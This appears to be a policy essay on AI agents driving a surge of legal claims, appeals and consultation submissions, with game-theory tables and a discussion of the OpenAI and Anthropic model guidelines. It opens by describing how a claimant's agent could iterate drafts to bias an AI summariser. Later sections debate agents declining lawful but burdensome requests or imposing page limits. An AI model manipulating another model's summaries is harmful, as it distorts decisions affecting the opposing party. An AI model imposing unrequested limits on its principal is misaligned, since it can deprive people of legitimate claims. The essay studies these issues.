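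Claimants may also write their submissions to influence the AI that summarises them. An agent could test hundreds of drafts on a similar model until one produced a favourable summary. Arbel argues that an AI summary is more neutral than a litigant's own because the model has no stake in the case, but the litigant does have a stake and could bias the summary this way.

The objection is strongest where people submit free text of any length. If a jobcentre asks only for the date of its decision, the amount in dispute and a payslip, a persuasive agent can improve little. Someone might forge the payslip, but the jobcentre can check it against the employer's records. South Korea has taken a small step in this direction by introducing a service that verifies case numbers, so courts don't have to search for precedents that AI has made up.

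### Removing the need to claim

When a government already knows who qualifies for a payment, it can send the money without an application. In 2020 the IRS used information it already had to pay pandemic relief automatically to most Americans. Many of the poorest people had not filed tax returns and had to register before they could be paid.

Automatic systems can also spread a mistake quickly. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Automatic payment works best when it depends on facts that records show reliably, such as a child's age, and poorly when it depends on things like the severity of someone's pain.

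Simpler entitlements leave people with less to argue about. The American standard deduction lets taxpayers subtract a flat amount from their income without listing expenses. After Congress nearly doubled it in 2017, the share of returns that itemised deductions fell from about 30% to about 11%. Taxpayers whose deductible expenses are well below the flat amount gain nothing from having an agent search for more receipts. But replacing individual assessment with a flat benefit would overpay some people and underpay those with the greatest needs. Broad standards, which some lawmakers prefer to detailed rules, would give agents more to argue about.

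Consultations need a different kind of simplification because participants are trying to change a decision, not claim a payment they are owed. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues for systems that produce shared benefits. A council might ask residents and the developer to plan a housing development together instead of counting the objections and letters of support that agents write about it, although this would take more of everyone's time.

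### Whether institutions decide the outcome

Courts will probably respond to a rise in cases even without reform. Arbel compares this to a thermostat. When there are too many lawsuits, judges and legislators make them harder to bring or win until the number falls. After prisoners' suits rose sharply in the early 1990s, Congress made prisoners exhaust their prison's complaints process before suing. In decisions in 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court required complaints to contain enough facts to make a claim plausible, partly because discovery had become so expensive. According to research Arbel cites, this requirement had little effect on filings, except those by people without lawyers.

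These adjustments may not last either. A plausibility test works partly because writing a convincing complaint takes skill, and AI agents now supply that skill cheaply. They can also guide a prisoner through the complaints process. Courts might then raise the standard again, which would leave people who can finally afford to sue with fewer legal rights than before and benefit wrongdoers. Arbel says readers should consider the wider argument disproven if AI has had no meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years. The near doubling of pro se suits in American federal courts since ChatGPT appeared makes that outcome unlikely.

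Institutions have a great deal of control over the volume. Fees cut British employment claims by two-thirds, and Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most flooding with the methods they used in earlier surges. The weaker part of the argument is the hope that they will choose good methods. An agency can add a fee or close an online form within weeks, while connecting official records so that people don't have to apply can take years and often needs new legislation. An agency that waits for the surge will usually have only the quick measures left, and the burden of these falls on people who give up. Because nobody counts those people, the agency may appear to have solved the problem.

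Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, add digital identity to the most vulnerable ones, and find out which responses are legal. NRV proposes that the German social courts offer assisted digital filing, which could guide claimants through the information a judge needs. This should shorten submissions without charging anyone or turning anyone away. But easier filing may also bring in more cases, and the courts would need enough judges to decide them.

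## What an AI agent owes to people other than its principal

An AI agent can serve its principal faithfully, obey the law and still help leave both sides of a dispute worse off. Its maker could limit what it does, as professional rules limit lawyers. But if only one side's agent holds back, that mostly hurts the person it works for, so limits are most useful when they bind both sides.

### Why both sides buy an agent

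Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages filed. A page costs $100 to write. An AI agent costs $20,000 and cuts the cost per page to $10. The contest model with unequal costs gives a company's profit when neither, one or both companies use an agent.

| | Rival has no agent | Rival has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no agent | $250,000 | $8,000 |
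| Company has an agent | $806,000 | $230,000 |

The $806,000 is the prize times the square of the company's ten-in-eleven chance of winning, or about $826,000, minus $20,000 for the agent.

Each company does better by buying the agent, whatever its rival does, but if both buy one, each ends up $20,000 poorer than if neither had. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes this kind of failure as conflict and distinguishes it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together. The paper points out that aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict when the principals want different things.

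Each company could lose far more than $20,000 if the supplier had no competitors and could charge a much higher fee. When its rival has an agent, a company makes $250,000 before the fee with an agent of its own and $8,000 without one, so it would pay up to about $242,000. At a fee of $240,000, both companies would still buy an agent, and each would keep $10,000.

Competition should hold the fee well below that. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that human advocates are expensive in adversarial work partly because the best ones are scarce, while anyone who has the software can copy it at almost no cost. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people will buy more computing power when more is at stake, and the price of representation may rise with the size of the dispute.

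### Insurers that deny and patients who appeal

In American health insurance, both insurers and patients have started to automate their side of claim disputes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. Patients can use services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable, which draft appeals with AI.

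In 2023, patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7% of treatment denials by Medicare Advantage plans (private plans, mostly for people over 65), according to KFF, a health policy research group. The insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so this doesn't mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. The figures also date from before AI drafting was common, so they show how much room there is for more appeals but don't measure AI's effect.

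The adoption game fits this dispute only partly, because in the game the money belongs to nobody until someone wins it. A patient who is owed treatment is enforcing a contract, and easier appeals could make wrongful denials less profitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment, and handling an appeal costs it $100. If 12% of patients appeal and 80% of those win, each refusal saves the insurer $892 on average. If agents raise the share who appeal to 60%, and 70% of those win, the average saving falls to $520.

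So more appeals would weaken the incentive to refuse but not remove it. The insurer could also use an agent to contest appeals. If that cut patients' success rate to 40%, the average saving would rise back to $700. A regulator could weaken the incentive further by fining the insurer for each denial that a patient overturns. At the 70% success rate, a fine of about $1,240 would eliminate the insurer's gain.

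If an insurer was right to refuse coverage, an appeal takes up the time of doctors and independent reviewers, and everyone who pays premiums bears the cost. An agent working for the patient can't always tell whether the refusal was right.

Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, so insurers can't leave that decision to software. But doctors also signed Cigna's denials, so a rule like this protects patients only if the clinician reads the file.

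### Limits on an agent, and the duties of lawyers and tax advisers

A developer could build several kinds of limit into an agent, and each would leave some gaming untouched.

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tell no lies | Invented facts, comments in other people's names | Truthful filings of any length |
| Break no laws | Fraud and tax evasion | Lawful gaming |
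| File nothing that is almost certain to fail | Hopeless claims | Good claims with hundreds of needless pages |
| Take no step meant only to burden someone | Dumping irrelevant documents on an opponent | Steps with a small legitimate purpose |
| File no more than a set amount | Escalation | Short, worthless claims |
| Warn the principal about costs to others | Harm the principal had overlooked | Harm the principal accepts |

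Lawyers already work under versions of most of these limits. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers to lie to a court, bring frivolous claims, or use methods whose only substantial purpose is to delay or burden someone. Lawyers must also tell the judge about binding precedent against their client if the other side hasn't cited it. In federal court, whoever signs a filing certifies that they aren't using it to harass the other side or needlessly raise its costs.

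Tax advisers owe the tax authority less than lawyers owe a court. An American practitioner who finds a mistake in a client's past return has to tell the client but not the IRS. The recent IRS guidance on AI doesn't change these duties. Britain's main accounting and tax bodies go further in restricting lawful gaming. Since 2017 they have forbidden members to create or promote highly artificial schemes that exploit gaps in the law, or schemes that defeat Parliament's clear intention.

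The British rule is the closest existing model for an agent that declines to exploit loopholes. It allows ordinary tax planning and applies equally to all members of the professional bodies that adopted it, so a firm that follows it doesn't lose clients to another member firm. Clients can still go to an adviser who belongs to none of these bodies.

But professional duties did not stop American lawyers from using discovery to wear opponents down. These duties also depend on a person who can lose a licence, which an agent doesn't have. When someone without a lawyer files an agent's 40-page brief in federal court, that person signs it and takes responsibility for its purpose, perhaps without understanding the brief.

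### Why obeying the law isn't enough

In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law for their principals. Human employees sometimes refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. An organisation that replaces them with obedient software loses that check, so the developer has to build in a substitute.

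The proposal deals with fraud and evasion, but nobody in the adoption game breaks a law. An agent that checked each step of the distressed asset trust against the rule for that step would also have found no violation. A law-following agent might even be better at gaming the rules than a careless human, because it would keep every step legal.

An agent's refusal to help would do more good where legality depends on purpose. General anti-avoidance rules and bans on filings meant to harass are hard to enforce because a judge has to infer intent. An agent that has read its principal's emails may know that a motion is meant only to delay the trial. If its maker requires it to take these rules seriously, it should refuse to draft the motion. The principal could respond by telling the agent less, as people sometimes do with lawyers.

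### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as they take more consequential actions. The new version puts faithfulness to human intent first, but it also covers third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of people affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms.

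The reference to professional norms, if taken seriously, could bring in much of what lawyers owe a court. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the guidance consists of defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from the level nobody can override to one that users can. A company can therefore probably get an agent to write ten briefs when one would be enough.

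Mowshowitz reports a new instruction that models should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. This applies to restrictions on the model's own behaviour and doesn't require it to avoid using gaps in the tax code. The unchangeable rules now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, but that doesn't rule out lawful gaming either.

One of OpenAI's firmer commitments may rule out some lawful activity. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz found these "red line" principles unchanged. Submitting comments in the names of people who never agreed to them would clearly breach this commitment. It is less clear whether an agent would breach it by helping 20,000 real people send a council nearly identical objections, since each of them is participating.

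OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model should not pursue the good of humanity on its own judgment, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone. Similarly, in a passage of the revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision.

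Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Anthropic holds that a good professional doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. When a lawful request might do harm, Claude is supposed to weigh the benefits against the harm, considering how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be and whether it would happen anyway.

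That last consideration makes small contributions to a large problem easy to excuse, because one more long complaint hardly changes a council's workload. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. This exercise is mainly for thinking about misuse, but it could also apply to congestion. If a thousand residents will ask for help with a complaint, writing two-page letters is a better policy than writing 40-page ones, and probably serves each resident at least as well.

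Both companies' guidelines describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Whether an agent should hold back

The case for restraint is clearest with a page limit. Without agents, each company in the $1 million dispute would file 2,500 pages. Suppose a developer's agents can file pages for $10 each, but the developer limits them to 2,500. The table gives a company's profit after it pays $20,000 for its agent.

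| | Rival's agent has no limit | Rival's agent is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Company's agent has no limit | $230,000 | $689,000 |
| Company's agent is limited | $113,000 | $455,000 |

If both agents have the limit, each company keeps nearly twice as much as if neither does, and the judge has no more to read than before AI. If only one agent has it, total spending on pages still falls from $500,000 to about $158,000, because the rival needs fewer pages to stay ahead. But the company with the limited agent has only a 16% chance of winning and makes $117,000 less than it would without the limit, so it would pay a competing developer up to that much for an unlimited agent.

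In 2025, OpenAI gave developers who build on its models broad latitude because it trusted that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users would do worse in an open market. But developers may also do worse for imposing restrictions that would leave every user better off.

Limiting an agent can also help the wrong side win, if the company with the limited agent is in the right. The same limit could make the tenant with a $2,000 deposit lose a just claim, or a patient lose a treatment, and they might not find out why the agent had stopped. A developer that declines to help with a lawful tax claim is also making tax policy, which it wasn't elected to do. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want agents that act only in their users' interests. They warn that companies can use alignment techniques to limit what people do, whether or not the companies'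 rules are legitimate.

This objection is much stronger against some limits than others. An agent can refuse to lie, or keep to a page limit that applies to both sides, without judging who deserves to win. To refuse weak claims, it has to judge the merits, often after hearing only one side. Krier's idea of a tireless advocate is compatible with the first two limits but not really with the third. Agents could still tell their principals that a claim is weak, which is advice some people would pay a lawyer for.

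A developer that supplies both sides of a dispute could apply the same limit to both, which no single lawyer can do. It could also find out beforehand whether a limit is needed by giving two copies of its agent opposite sides of the same dispute and measuring how many pages they file, how often they settle, and whether the better claim wins. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon deal with one another. Rival developers might break competition law if they agreed on a limit among themselves, but a court can set one for everybody.

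### When one side has the better agent

When some people have better agents than others, it is harder to argue that whichever agent is asked to help should show restraint. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) distinguishes between having an agent, having a good one, and having many. It cites studies in which a company's more capable agent consistently got better deals out of a consumer's weaker one. Equal access wouldn't fully solve this, since some people are better than others at directing the same agent.

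In the contest model, if one side's agent produces a page for $10 and the other's produces one of the same quality for $20, the first side wins two times out of three. Limiting both sides to 2,500 pages would make the chances even again, because both can easily afford that many. The limit wouldn't help if one agent's pages were more persuasive.

Sharp and colleagues also warn that public services may adapt to people with good agents and become harder for everyone else to use. A hospital billing office that expects machine-readable disputes with every document attached may take longer to process a handwritten letter. Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people who now miss out on them.

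Who controls the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues use the term "bowling-shoe agent" for one that the platform hosting a transaction lends to its customers, as a bowling alley lends shoes. Such an agent is convenient and can use the platform's own data, but it may steer people towards what suits the platform. For example, a free appeals assistant that an insurer offered to patients might find the right form in seconds but never mention the independent review that the insurer would rather avoid. In such cases, more loyalty to the principal is an improvement.

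### Agents that settle, share and commit

Two companies with agents each expect to gain $250,000 from a fight, not counting what they have already paid for the agents. If they split the $1 million evenly on the first day, each gets $500,000. An agent could propose this immediately, and it would not lose hourly fees by settling early. But many human disputes also end because people get impatient. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to negotiate for longer and hold many negotiations at once, because they are limited by computing power, not time.

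Sharing information can make settlement more likely. In Abramowicz's example, a plaintiff thinks a $100,000 claim has a 60% chance of succeeding and the defendant thinks 45%, so with trial costs of $5,000 each they go to court. If their agents exchanged the main documents and the estimates moved to 55% and 50%, the plaintiff would accept anything above $50,000 and the defendant would pay up to $55,000. But each side has a reason to hide the documents that hurt its case, so the exchange has to be mutual and easy to check.

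Agents might also be able to make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work from 2004 on players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each company submits a program that files 2,500 pages if the other company's program is identical, and otherwise files as many pages as are profitable. If both do, each makes $455,000. A company that submits any other program faces an unrestricted rival and makes at most $230,000, so neither has a reason to switch.

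In practice, a company would have to prove which program it was running and that it hadn't also hired a second agent or a law firm. The other side also can't learn much about how a large neural network will behave by reading its code. The two companies could get much the same result by agreeing on a page limit and asking the judge to enforce it. Agents can help by proposing such a limit early and working out what each side would save.

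The ability to commit can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers. An insurer whose agent could credibly promise to fight every appeal to the end, whatever the cost, might deter patients with good cases from appealing. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in such decisions and limiting what agents can commit to.

Cooperation between agents can also hurt people outside the deal. Hadfield and Koh discuss experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners, and there is similar evidence from German petrol stations. Two bidders for a public contract would save money if their agents agreed not to compete, but the taxpayer would pay for it. Mutual restraint is therefore desirable only where the extra effort of competing would have been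 wasted.

### Charging agents for the work they cause

Some congestion involves too many people for their agents to strike a deal. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. An agent can write a tailored cover letter for every vacancy, so applicants send far more applications, and employers find it harder to pick the right person. The researchers suggest charging users of agents for the burden they impose on others. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages.

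A charge like this would work well in the licence contest. When a page cost $1 to write, the two firms filed 500,000 pages and the ministry spent $2.5 million reading them. If the ministry charged $5 a page, the firms would pay $6 for each one. They would still spend $500,000 in total, but would file only about 83,000 pages. About $417,000 of their spending would go to the ministry, which would cover the whole cost of reading those pages. The firms would be no worse off, because each would spend the same amount for the same chance of winning.

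A filing fee would hurt the tenant with a $2,000 deposit somewhat, as any filing fee hurts people with little money. A court could let everyone file the first ten pages free and charge for the rest. Both the tenant's agent and the landlord's would then have a good reason to keep their filings short.
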